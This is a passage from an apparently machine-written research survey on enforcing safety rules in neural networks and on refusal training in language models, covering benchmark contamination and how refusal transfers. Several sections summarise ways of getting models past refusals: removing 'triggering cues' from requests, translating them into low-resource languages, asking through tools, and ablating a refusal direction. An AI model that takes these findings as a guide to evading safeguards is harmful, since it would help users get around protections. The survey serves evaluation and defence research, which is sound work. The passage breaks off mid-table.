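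Leino and colleagues add a *self-correcting layer* to the end of the network without changing its weights. When the scores break a rule, the layer rearranges them. Suppose the scores are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, with "clear of conflict" first, and the input falls under property 2. "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which the rule forbids. The layer changes the list to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, which satisfies the rule and keeps the second advisory as the recommendation. The layer keeps the original recommendation whenever the rules allow it.

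| Networks | Method | Safe on the applicable rules | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 originally unsafe | ART | 36 | 94.4% |
| 36 originally unsafe | Self-correcting layer | 36 | 100.0% |
| 9 originally safe | ART | 9 | 94.3% |
| 9 originally safe | Self-correcting layer | 9 | 100.0% |

The accuracy figures measure agreement with the original networks. Those networks' training data is not public, so the test used 5,000 random inputs for each network, with the original network's answers as labels. The self-correcting layer scored perfectly because none of these inputs needed a different recommendation. Some unsafe inputs do need one, because property 8 allows only "clear of conflict" or weak left. ART's loss of nearly six points also measures disagreement with the original networks, so some of the changed answers could in principle be improvements.

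Leino and colleagues used nine of the ten rules. They left out Property 1 because it limits the value of a score rather than its rank, and their layer can only enforce orderings.

The two methods should behave differently on rules the developer leaves out. The self-correcting layer changes nothing unless a listed rule fails, so a network that breaks an unlisted rule will nearly always keep breaking it. ART changes the weights, which can improve or worsen the network's behaviour on any input. The published comparison scores both methods only on the rules they were given.

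Training on more rules at once is also harder. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used a loop that finds violations, retrains the network to remove them, and runs a verifier once the search finds no more. It fixed property 2 in the network N₂,₉, which had 99.8% accuracy afterwards. When they tried to repair the same network for properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 together, the loop ran out of time after three hours. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that such loops can run forever when the rule covers an unbounded set of inputs, but they left open whether this can happen for bounded sets like those in ACAS Xu.

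### Repairing part of one rule

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repaired N₂,₉ on only part of property 8 and tested it on other parts. The property covers a five-dimensional region of encounters. They chose ten two-dimensional slices of this region that contained violations and required the network to satisfy the property at every point on them.

Repairing a ReLU network is difficult because changing a weight changes the output directly and can also switch ReLUs on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. One copy stays fixed and determines which ReLUs are on, and the other calculates the output. When only one layer of the second copy changes, the output at each point changes in proportion to the change in the weights. Within each piece of a slice where no ReLU switches, the output is linear, so checking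 the corners is enough. This reduces the infinitely many points in the slices to just over 150,000, and a standard optimisation program finds the smallest change to the layer that meets the requirements at all of them. The repair took about 21 seconds.

They then tested the network on 5,466 further violations of property 8, taken from 12 other slices. The repaired network handled 5,176 of these (94.69%) correctly, along with all 5,466 points in a control set that the original network had handled correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning left fewer violations, 216 instead of 290, but caused errors on 650 of the control points. A gentler form of fine-tuning, limited to one of the last two layers, fixed all the further violations and caused errors on fewer than 1% of the control points. However, it left some errors among the sampled repair points and gave no guarantee about the slices.

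These results only measure transfer within property 8, so they give no evidence about property 2, which N₂,₉ also violates. The test points for property 8 are also not independent. If points on the same slice had a correlation of 0.2, the 5,466 points on 12 slices would give about as much information as 60 independent points.

### Training on one rule and verifying another

The closest thing to a test across rules comes from image classifiers. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared several definitions of robustness, all of which apply to the same box around an image:

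- *Classification robustness*: the right label keeps the highest score.
- *Standard robustness*: the outputs move by no more than a fixed amount δ.
- *Lipschitz robustness*: the outputs move by no more than L times the distance that the input moved.

Their setup has no usable loss function for classification robustness, so they trained on a stricter version that requires the correct label's score to stay above a threshold. They trained small networks on one definition at a time and ran a verifier on 200 test images. The table gives the percentage of images for which each definition held.

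| Images | Rule verified | No rule in training | Strict classification in training | Standard in training | Lipschitz in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Clothing | Standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Clothing | Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Road signs | Classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Road signs | Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
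| Road signs | Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On clothing images, training for standard robustness raises the score on that rule by 65.3 points and the score on classification robustness by half a point, or one image out of 200. On road signs, the gains are 24 points and 2.5 points, so about a tenth of the improvement transfers to classification robustness.

When the network is unsure, it can break one of the two rules while obeying the other. Suppose it gives the right label a probability of 51%. A drop to 49% barely changes the output but can flip the label, which breaks only the classification rule. A jump to 91% keeps the label but may change the output by far more than the standard rule allows.

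Lipschitz training did much better. It produced more standard robustness than training for standard robustness did, although no image satisfied the Lipschitz rule. This is partly because the Lipschitz rule was stricter. Inputs could move by up to 0.1 and L was 10, so the Lipschitz rule let the outputs move by at most 1, while the standard rule allowed 10. A network could therefore miss the Lipschitz target by a wide margin and still meet the standard one. Casadio and colleagues recommend training on the stronger rule in order to verify the weaker one. This is sensible when a stronger rule exists, but in most pairs of safety rules, neither implies the other. The Lipschitz rule does not imply classification robustness, but training on it also raised classification robustness on clothing to 34%. On road signs it reached only 4.5%.

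These rules are all versions of the idea that small changes should have small effects. Transfer between rules about different situations, like those in ACAS Xu, could easily be weaker.

### Leaving out one aircraft rule

A leave-one-property-out experiment on ACAS Xu, with the same design as BELUGA, would directly measure whether networks trained on some safety rules obey others. For each network, a developer would train three versions on the same ordinary data: one with no rules, one with every applicable rule except one, and one with all of them. A verifier would then check whether each version obeys the rule omitted from the second.

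Recording only a verifier's yes or no could distort the result, because it would miss partial progress. It would help to record how badly the worst input breaks the rule, or what share of the region breaks it. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues already calculate a suitable quantity, which is negative exactly when an input violates the rule and grows more negative as the violation gets worse.

The choice of labels matters even more, because labels taken from the original networks, as in the tests above, include those networks' mistakes. Training on them with the ordinary loss would lead the new network to break the omitted rule, and transfer would look worse than it is. Labels from the original lookup table would avoid these mistakes.

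Compliance with most of the rules also has little room to improve. Property 2 accounts for 33 of the 35 violations on Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' list, so it is the main rule on which training could show a benefit. If the baseline already satisfies a rule, omitting that rule from training can show only whether training on the others makes the network break it. Property 1 covers exactly the same encounters as property 2 and limits how badly "clear of conflict" can score. An experiment that omits property 2 but trains on property 1 would be testing something close to a paraphrase of a training rule, so it should also include a run that omits both.

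### Agents that receive the rule as an input

All of these experiments fix the rule during training. Another approach gives the network the rule as input, so that one agent can follow many rules, including some it has never seen. The rules are often written in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A warehouse robot might receive the rule "eventually reach the charger, then the loading bay, and always avoid the stairs". Some guard classifiers for language models also read a written policy, which raises the question of whether they can apply policies they were not trained on.

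An unseen rule can be new in very different ways. Suppose a warehouse has five locations, including a charger and a staircase, and every rule has the form "go to X, then to Y, and always avoid Z", where X, Y and Z are different locations. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible rules. A developer who trains on 48 of them and tests on the other 12 can say that the test rules are new. But each location fills each role in 12 of the 60 rules, so a random split will almost certainly leave examples of every location in every role in training. The agent will then have practised reaching the charger, avoiding the stairs and doing things in order, and will only have to combine these skills to follow the test rules.

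The combination can still be difficult, for example if the shortest route to the charger uses the stairs. But a rule such as "whenever the alarm sounds, return to the charger within a minute" requires the agent to keep watching for an event, respond each time it happens, and keep track of a deadline. Nothing in the 48 training rules rewarded any of that, and the agent may not have learned what "whenever" means. Success on the 12 new combinations therefore doesn't show that the agent can follow new kinds of rule. A more informative test would report separate scores for new combinations, longer rules, new locations and new logical operators.

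For some rules, a developer does not have to rely on transfer. Leino and colleagues' self-correcting layer can enforce a new ordering rule without retraining the network. For agents that act over time, they describe *shields*, which check whether the agent is heading towards an unsafe state and, if so, correct its action. A shield needs a model of how actions change the environment. Both the layer and the shield protect only against violations that somebody has specified.

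## How much do safety training data and refusal benchmarks overlap?

For language models, developers can count how many test prompts also appear in the training data. In one audit of three refusal benchmarks, the share of such prompts ranged from 0.4% to 19.6%. These counts do not measure how much the overlap raises a refusal score. Topics and hazard categories overlap far more than individual prompts do, because training sets and benchmarks draw on the same few collections and lists.

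### How models learn to refuse

The simplest way to train refusal is with *demonstrations*, which for refusal pair a harmful prompt with a response that declines it. Training makes the model more likely to give that response. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open language models, used about 939,000 prompts for training on demonstrations, about 12% of them from three safety collections (WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot). The safety data also includes harmless requests, which help keep the model from refusing everything.

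A *preference pair* is a prompt with two replies, one marked as better. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, made 3,000 pairs for one of their comparison models from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. They chose prompts with one reply of each kind and marked the safe one as better. A common training method for such pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

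loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the better reply and y⁻ the worse one, π is the model's current probability of giving a particular reply, and π₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.49 if β is 0.1 and training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely.

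In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies, a reward model or guard classifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The prompts usually still come from a fixed collection. Tulu's training used reinforcement learning only for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and taught refusal with demonstrations and preference pairs.

### Shared sources and hazard lists

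All three methods need many harmful requests, and researchers get a lot of them from the same places. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) combines requests from public collections, including training sets and benchmarks. WildJailbreak supplied 48,429 of them, almost ten times as many as the next largest source, WildGuardMix.

The same dataset can be used for training in one project and testing in another, or for both in one project. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) trained models on WildJailbreak and tested them on HarmBench and WildJailbreak's own test items. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) made its training data from HarmBench, used HarmBench to help choose among the trained models, and tested them on part of WildGuardMix. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) trained a guard classifier partly on WildGuardMix and tested it on replies from HarmBench and BeaverTails.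 *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) used BeaverTails for both training and testing. The table shows how these projects and a few others used seven datasets.

| Collection | Used in training by | Used in testing by |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench: 520 harmful requests | Chua and colleagues, to locate the internal signals that their method trains | Lu and colleagues |
| BeaverTails: prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe | Lu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues; *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
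| HarmBench: 400 harmful requests | *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* | *WildTeaming at Scale*; *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
| WildJailbreak: direct and disguised requests | *Tulu 3*; *WildTeaming at Scale* | *WildTeaming at Scale* |
| WildGuardMix: harmful and harmless prompts | *Tulu 3*; *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* |
| SORRY-Bench: 440 harmful requests | – | Fraser and colleagues |
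| XSTest: 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that may look unsafe | – | Lu and colleagues; Chua and colleagues |

The refusal benchmarks share few prompts with each other. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combined 1,973 prompts from HarmBench, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and two other benchmarks, and had 1,946 left after removing repeats. Most of the 27 repeats probably come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 requests, some of them borrowed from AdvBench. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) removed the shared requests from StrongREJECT and had 288 left, which implies that about 25 were borrowed.

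Training and test prompts can be worded differently but come from the same list of hazards. The training data for the classifier HiveTraceGuard-Pro has 14 main harm categories, such as weapons, drugs and self-harm, which its developers matched to the MLCommons hazard list. Thirteen of the 14 also match a category in one of the classifier's tests. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a training set of harmful requests and answers, which a language model generated from some examples and a wide range of categories. This method can produce any number of new prompts without adding a new kind of harm.

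### The audit of AdvBench, XSTest and BeaverTails

Lu and colleagues tested whether the last text in pretraining affects how well a model keeps its refusals later. They trained copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on another 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), using a different source for each copy. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text that described harmful scenarios and critiqued unsafe answers. Every copy then had the same fine-tuning, which included refusal demonstrations, followed by DPO on general preferences. DPO made all the copies refuse less, so Lu and colleagues measured "protection", which is how much less the safety copy's refusal rate fell than the web copy's, in percentage points.

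They checked the test prompts against the sources of the safety text.

| Benchmark | Prompts tested | Prompts that overlapped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 2 | 0.4% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| BeaverTails | 1,000 | 196 | 19.6% |

Of the 196 BeaverTails matches, 185 were exact. The high number is unsurprising, because BeaverTails was one of the sources of the safety text. The audit covered that text but not the refusal demonstrations, which were the same for every copy.

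Lu and colleagues then reported their main results without the overlapping prompts, which left 804 prompts for BeaverTails. The safety copy still lost less refusal on all three benchmarks, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the overlapping prompts or on BeaverTails. Its protection was 3.3 points on AdvBench, 5.2 on BeaverTails and 16.2 on XSTest, with an average of 8.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9 over three training seeds.

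The paper also gives an average of 9.1 points for the unfiltered prompts. The 0.9-point difference is not a reliable estimate of the overlap's effect, because the two averages may come from different runs. In an independent rerun, protection on AdvBench was 4.6 points instead of 3.3, although only two AdvBench prompts overlapped.

The counts do limit how much the shared prompts can add to a refusal score directly. Let f be the share of test prompts that overlap, a the refusal rate on those prompts, and b the rate on the rest. Then

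overall refusal rate − b = f(a − b)

The difference cannot exceed f, so the shared prompts could add at most 0.4 points on AdvBench and 19.6 on BeaverTails. If a model refused 95% of the shared BeaverTails prompts and 85% of the others, the overlap would add about two points. This calculation leaves out any effect that training on the shared prompts has on the others. A model trained on the 196 shared BeaverTails prompts may also refuse the other 804 more often, because they come from the same source and cover the same harms.

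### Filters that leave the topics in place

Chua and colleagues trained their method on the Circuit Breakers data and found none of its prompts in their four jailbreak test sets. They also found that PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of their preference pairs, shared topics with those test sets but no exact prompts.

An exact comparison is also a weak check for jailbreak prompts, because the attacks in these test sets rewrite a request, for example as a persuasive appeal or a piece of code. If Chua and colleagues compared only the rewritten prompts, they could have missed a training prompt that matched the original request. They also don't report checking the 300 AdvBench prompts they used to locate the model's internal signals.

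The Circuit Breakers team filtered its data against HarmBench's standard requests. It removed any generated sample that scored above 0.3 against one of them on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Standard requests make up only half of the benchmark. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) counts 199 of them, along with 99 requests set in a longer scenario and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. The filter didn't remove topics, since the team had deliberately chosen a wide range of harm categories.

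*Tulu 3* describes a more general rule. A test prompt counts as matched if more than half of its tokens fall within runs of eight consecutive tokens that also appear in a single training prompt. A training set counts as contaminated if it matches more than 2% of the prompts in any test. By that threshold, the overlaps Lu and colleagues found for AdvBench and XSTest would be acceptable, but the one for BeaverTails would not.

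To reduce overlap with its safety tests, the Tulu team removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 5.4% of a set of real conversations between users and GPT-4. These are shares of the training data, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of test prompts in the audit above. The real conversations may have overlapped most because users often copy jailbreak prompts from one another. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data had a similar source of overlap. It overlapped with 10% of the items in S-Eval, a benchmark of attacks, and all of those items were in a category built from public jailbreak templates.

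After this filtering, the smaller Tulu model averaged 93.1 on six safety tests at the end of the demonstration stage, compared with 74.7 without the safety data. The safety data added 18.4 points even after the team had removed the near-copies its rule could detect. The average does not show how much of this gain came from kinds of request that the safety data covered.

### What each detection method can see

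Suppose the training data contains this request:

"Explain how to open my neighbour's front door without a key while she is away"

The table compares it with six possible test prompts. Each word counts as one token in the word-sequence results, and the last column shows how a language model would probably answer if asked whether the two prompts request the same thing.

| Test prompt | Exact match | Tulu's eight-token rule | Any shared run of 13 tokens | BLEU above 0.3 | Model judge |
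|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same sentence with "back" instead of "front" | No | Yes, 8 of 15 words | No | Yes, 0.80 | Probably |
| The same sentence after a 200-word story | No | No, 15 of 215 words | Yes | No | Probably |
| "The woman next door has gone on holiday. How can I get into her house if I haven't got keys?" | No | No | No | No | Probably |
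| "Explain how to open my front door without a key while my landlord is away" | No | No | No | Yes, 0.61 | Probably not |
| "What is the quietest way to break a jeweller's window at night?" | No | No | No | No | Probably not |

*Tmax* (2026), a paper on agents that use a computer's command line, used the 13-token rule. This rule catches the request hidden in a story but misses the version with a single changed word. Tulu's rule catches the changed version but misses the story when the story is in the test. If the story were in the training data and the plain request were in the test, Tulu's rule would catch the overlap, because it measures the share of the test prompt that matches.

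None of the word-sequence methods detects the paraphrase about the woman next door. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which rephrased test items evaded such methods, and training on those items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. Translation causes the same problem. The tests of HiveTraceGuard-Pro include Russian and English versions of the same prompt-injection attacks. A scan for shared word sequences found that 27.1% of the Russian version overlapped with the training data, but only 0.07% of the English version.

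*Embedding similarity* can detect reworded prompts. A model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and a program compares the lists. The threshold for a match is hard to choose. *Optimsyn* (2026) used a similarity of 0.85, while the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) treated anything from 0.75 to 0.95 as a possible paraphrase. The Tulu team tried embeddings but preferred to match word sequences, because they found it hard to distinguish paraphrases from prompts that were merely similar.

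In the example, the request about the landlord might be closer to the training prompt than the paraphrase is, even though a locked-out tenant may deserve an answer. A strict filter would then remove a useful harmless example and keep the paraphrase. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers had this kind of trouble with harmless Russian prompts on the same topics as harmful ones. One of their early rules, based on runs of four characters, removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training data.

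Researchers can also use embeddings to choose test prompts that are less similar to the training prompts. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) compared WildJailbreak prompts with training prompts in the same category and kept those with below-median similarity. This reduces overlap in wording and subject, but the harm categories remain the same, and a median cutoff keeps about half the candidates even if all of them closely resemble the training prompts.

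A model judge can tell the paraphrase from the prompt about the landlord's door, but it makes mistakes, and checking every pair takes a lot of compute. With 50,000 training prompts and 500 test prompts, there are 25 million pairs. Developers can reduce the work by using embeddings to find the closest pairs and having the judge check only those. A judge asked whether two prompts request the same thing should leave the prompt about the jeweller's window in the test. To find property overlap, the developer has to ask whether both prompts concern burglary.

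*Membership inference* tests whether a model was trained on a given text by examining the model instead of its training data, so outsiders can try it when a company keeps the data secret. One version, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of the tokens in the text to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. An unusually high average suggests that the training data contained the text. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) applied this test to Llama-2-7B-Chat and found a low probability that the model had been trained on the paper's own fine-tuning data.

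Token probabilities give little evidence of whether a model was trained on a short refusal prompt. If a test uses only the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the result for a 15-word request depends on about three words. Fine-tuning also often teaches a model to predict only the reply, so the prompt itself may leave little trace. The result also depends on a threshold, which *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) set using scores on other datasets. The paper's second test, in which the model tries to guess a hidden answer option, requires multiple-choice questions.

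Every method in the table correctly classifies the request about the jeweller's window as new, although it has property overlap with the training request.

### Counts and effects

The evidence on refusal benchmarks consists mostly of counts of overlapping prompts. None of these studies retrained a model without those prompts to see how much its refusal score changed. The Tulu team saw small drops in average performance after several rounds of decontamination, but that average also covered skills such as mathematics and coding, and the removed data may have been useful for training regardless of the overlap.

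The closest figures come from HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which is a guard classifier rather than a chat model. Its developers removed overlapping items from the tests and calculated the scores again:

- On Aegis-2.0, a moderation test in which 21.3% of the prompts overlapped, removing the 199 exact matches changed the F1 score from 0.8229 to 0.8230. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The strictest filter lowered the score to 0.809.
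- On S-Eval, removing the whole category of public jailbreak templates lowered the share of attacks caught from 80.6% to 78.4%. The classifier had caught 99.6% of that category, but the category may simply have been easy.
- On the Russian prompt-injection test, the classifier missed only four attacks, so removing items could hardly change the score.

Overlap can matter much more in tests of knowledge and reasoning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies each of six benchmarks. That model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for one fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples.

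Seeing the exact test prompts in training may raise refusal scores less than it raises mathematics scores. Each mathematics problem has its own answer, so memorising it helps, but the right response to every prompt on a refusal benchmark is to decline. A model that has learned to refuse burglary requests will probably refuse a burglary prompt on the benchmark even if that prompt was not in its training data. If so, most of the inflation in refusal scores comes from properties that the training data and the benchmark share, and removing duplicate prompts will hardly reduce it. The small changes for HiveTraceGuard-Pro fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence about a model that writes answers.

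A direct experiment would train one version of a chat model on some of the test prompts, a second on an equal number of other prompts from the same source, and a third on data with the whole harm category left out. Comparing the first two versions' scores on those test prompts would show the effect of shared items, and comparing the last two versions' scores would show the effect of shared properties.

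## Does trained refusal extend to requests unlike the training data?

Refusal training usually helps models refuse, to some extent, requests in hazard categories that the training data left out. It helps much less reliably with indirect wording, with languages that have little training text, and with requests that a model can carry out through software tools. The evidence on hazard categories is easiest to interpret because the researchers trained the models themselves and knew what they had left out. Most experiments on language and tools use finished models whose safety data is secret, so outsiders can only guess how much the test requests differ from the training data.

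### Hazard categories

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained to follow instructions, with no safety training. They then trained copies of it on 1,000 more examples each, half of them about ordinary helpfulness. The other 500 covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" copies. Because one request can belong to two categories, they removed weapons requests from the harassment set and misinformation requests from the illegal set, so that weapons and misinformation could serve as held-out properties.

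A larger model had written the example replies by revising harmful answers to fit one of four ethical "constitutions", such as a consequentialist one. Under every constitution, narrow training made the model significantly safer, both on HarmBench as a whole and on the category removed from its training data. But the constitutions ranked differently after broad and narrow training, so a developer who compared only the broadly trained models could pick a constitution whose benefits transfer less well. The illegal-acts set also covers a wide category and probably still resembled many HarmBench requests.

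*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports harmful-response rates for categories that were rare in training rather than absent. After standard DPO on preference pairs, three models gave harmful responses to 16.5% of test prompts in categories that made up at least 5% of the training data, and to 29.7% in rarer ones. The rare categories supplied 14% of the training prompts but 38.6% of the test prompts, which came from the refusal benchmarks AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. The overall harmful-response rate on the test prompts was about 22%. A test with the same mix of categories as the training data would have made the models look safer, with a rate of about 18%.

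A staged training method from the same paper cut the harmful rates to 4.4% for common categories and 7.5% for rare ones. The rare rate was still about 1.7 times the common rate, compared with 1.8 times under standard DPO. The rare categories may also have been inherently harder. Economic harm, for example, made up 3.4% of the training data and had a harmful rate of 32.6% under standard DPO.

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests a reason why refusal training transfers only partially. In three models, the internal signals for different kinds of harm share a general harmfulness signal. Each also has a part specific to its category, which can cause refusal too. Training a model to refuse burglary requests could therefore strengthen both the general signal, which helps it refuse fraud requests, and a burglary-specific signal, which does not.

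*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) varied the number of topics in DPO training from one to six and the number of jailbreak styles from one to twelve. Greater variety did not significantly lower the success rate of attacks, and the amount of data mattered more. Success rates differed slightly between topics but much more between attack styles, which suggests that trained refusal transfers less easily to new attack styles than to new topics.

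### Indirect wording

Many benchmark requests are worded in ways that make their harmfulness obvious. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) use the term "triggering cues" for words and phrases with overtly negative or sensitive connotations, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". They found these cues throughout AdvBench and HarmBench, along with many nearly identical requests.

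Golchin and Wetter measured repetition with embedding similarity, where 1 means that two texts have the same embedding. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests have a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% do at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K's mathematics problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive, with 16% of its standard requests duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of an equally large GSM8K sample. For their main experiment, they kept one request from each group of AdvBench near-duplicates, which left 207.

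They then tested ten models on the original requests and on versions that kept the intent but removed the cues. The table gives the average share of requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Benchmark | Requests | With the cues | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Revising the requests affected every model. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to the original AdvBench requests, but 81% of the revised ones succeeded. At least 70% of the revised requests succeeded against every model on every benchmark. The standard for success was also stricter for revised requests, because an answer had to be usable in practice as well as unsafe.

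The revision changed more than vocabulary, so the cues may not account for the whole increase. GPT-5.1 both wrote the revised requests and judged the answers, so if it wrongly thought that a revision had kept its harmful intent, it could repeat the mistake as judge. But such errors alone are unlikely to explain an average rise of nearly 70 points or more. The link to training is less certain, because Golchin and Wetter infer that developers' private safety data contains similar cues but did not train a model to check.

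*StealthGraph* (2026) compared fine-tuning on direct and indirect harmful requests from specialised fields. After fine-tuning on direct requests, a model still complied with 14.5% of the requests in one set of indirect versions and 25.0% in another. After fine-tuning on indirect requests, it complied with 12.0% of the second set. However, the comparison favours the indirect training requests because the same procedure generated them and the test requests.

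### Languages

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-14B complied with harmful requests from WildGuardMix in five languages. The rate was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Some of the compliant answers may be of little use if the model writes these languages badly, but its refusals in English clearly do not transfer to Tajik.

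Newer models can do far better. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) expanded 200 HarmBench requests into 60 languages. "Localised" versions mention local groups, events or institutions. The first three results columns show how often each model gave an unsafe answer, and the last shows how often it refused harmless prompts built from the same sentence templates.

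| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
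| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

English scores don't reliably predict scores in other languages. Olmo had a perfect English score but failed on 13.7% of the translated requests, while Llama did worst in English. Localised requests succeeded less often than translated ones in seven of the eight models, although Neuwinger and colleagues found that some exposed failures that translation alone had missed. The translated versions replace some details of the original request, so they differ from it in more than language. An average over 60 languages can hide a very high failure rate in one of them.

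Neuwinger and colleagues also made training data from 2,500 WildGuardMix requests in 44 languages. They assigned 2,000 of the original requests to training and 500 to testing, and kept every translation and variant in the same set as its source.

Transfer between languages also depends on how well the model has learned to refuse in the source language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) looked for a *refusal direction*, a pattern in a model's internal activations that accompanies refusal. Removing the pattern found with Japanese, Korean or Russian prompts made models comply more often in many other languages as well. Removing the pattern found with prompts in Yoruba, in which the models refused poorly, had much less effect on other languages. It therefore seems that models use a shared refusal mechanism in languages with good refusal training and have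 not fully acquired it in the others.

### Tools

A model connected to tools can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, for example by sending money or changing a student's grade. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law for *Behavior Beyond Text*, each with a chat version and versions for a model with tools. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or bypassing an approval. The table covers tool requests without extra pressure in the prompt. The last column shows runs with safety reminders in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

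| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, among requests refused in chat | The same, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R has the lowest rate mainly because it made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. False alarms can explain little of the gap, since the checks flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs.

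The versions for models with tools named specific tools, so their wording differed from the chat versions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoided this problem by using identical prompts. Prompts that the model refused in text-only chat led to violations at rates of up to 85% once it had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in six frontier models, including 219 cases in which the system prompt stressed safety. Changing the system prompt's wording moved the rate of safe tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

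Gupta and colleagues also found that the refusal direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. A weak refusal signal therefore only partly explains the unsafe calls.

### Over-refusal

A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, made LLaMA models substantially safer. When too many were added, the models began to refuse safe requests that superficially resembled unsafe ones.

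These mistakes help reveal what a model has learned. A refusal benchmark full of alarming words cannot distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that recognises the words, because both will refuse. Their behaviour differs when the words and the harm come apart. Suppose a chat model has these refusal rates, which are invented:

| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
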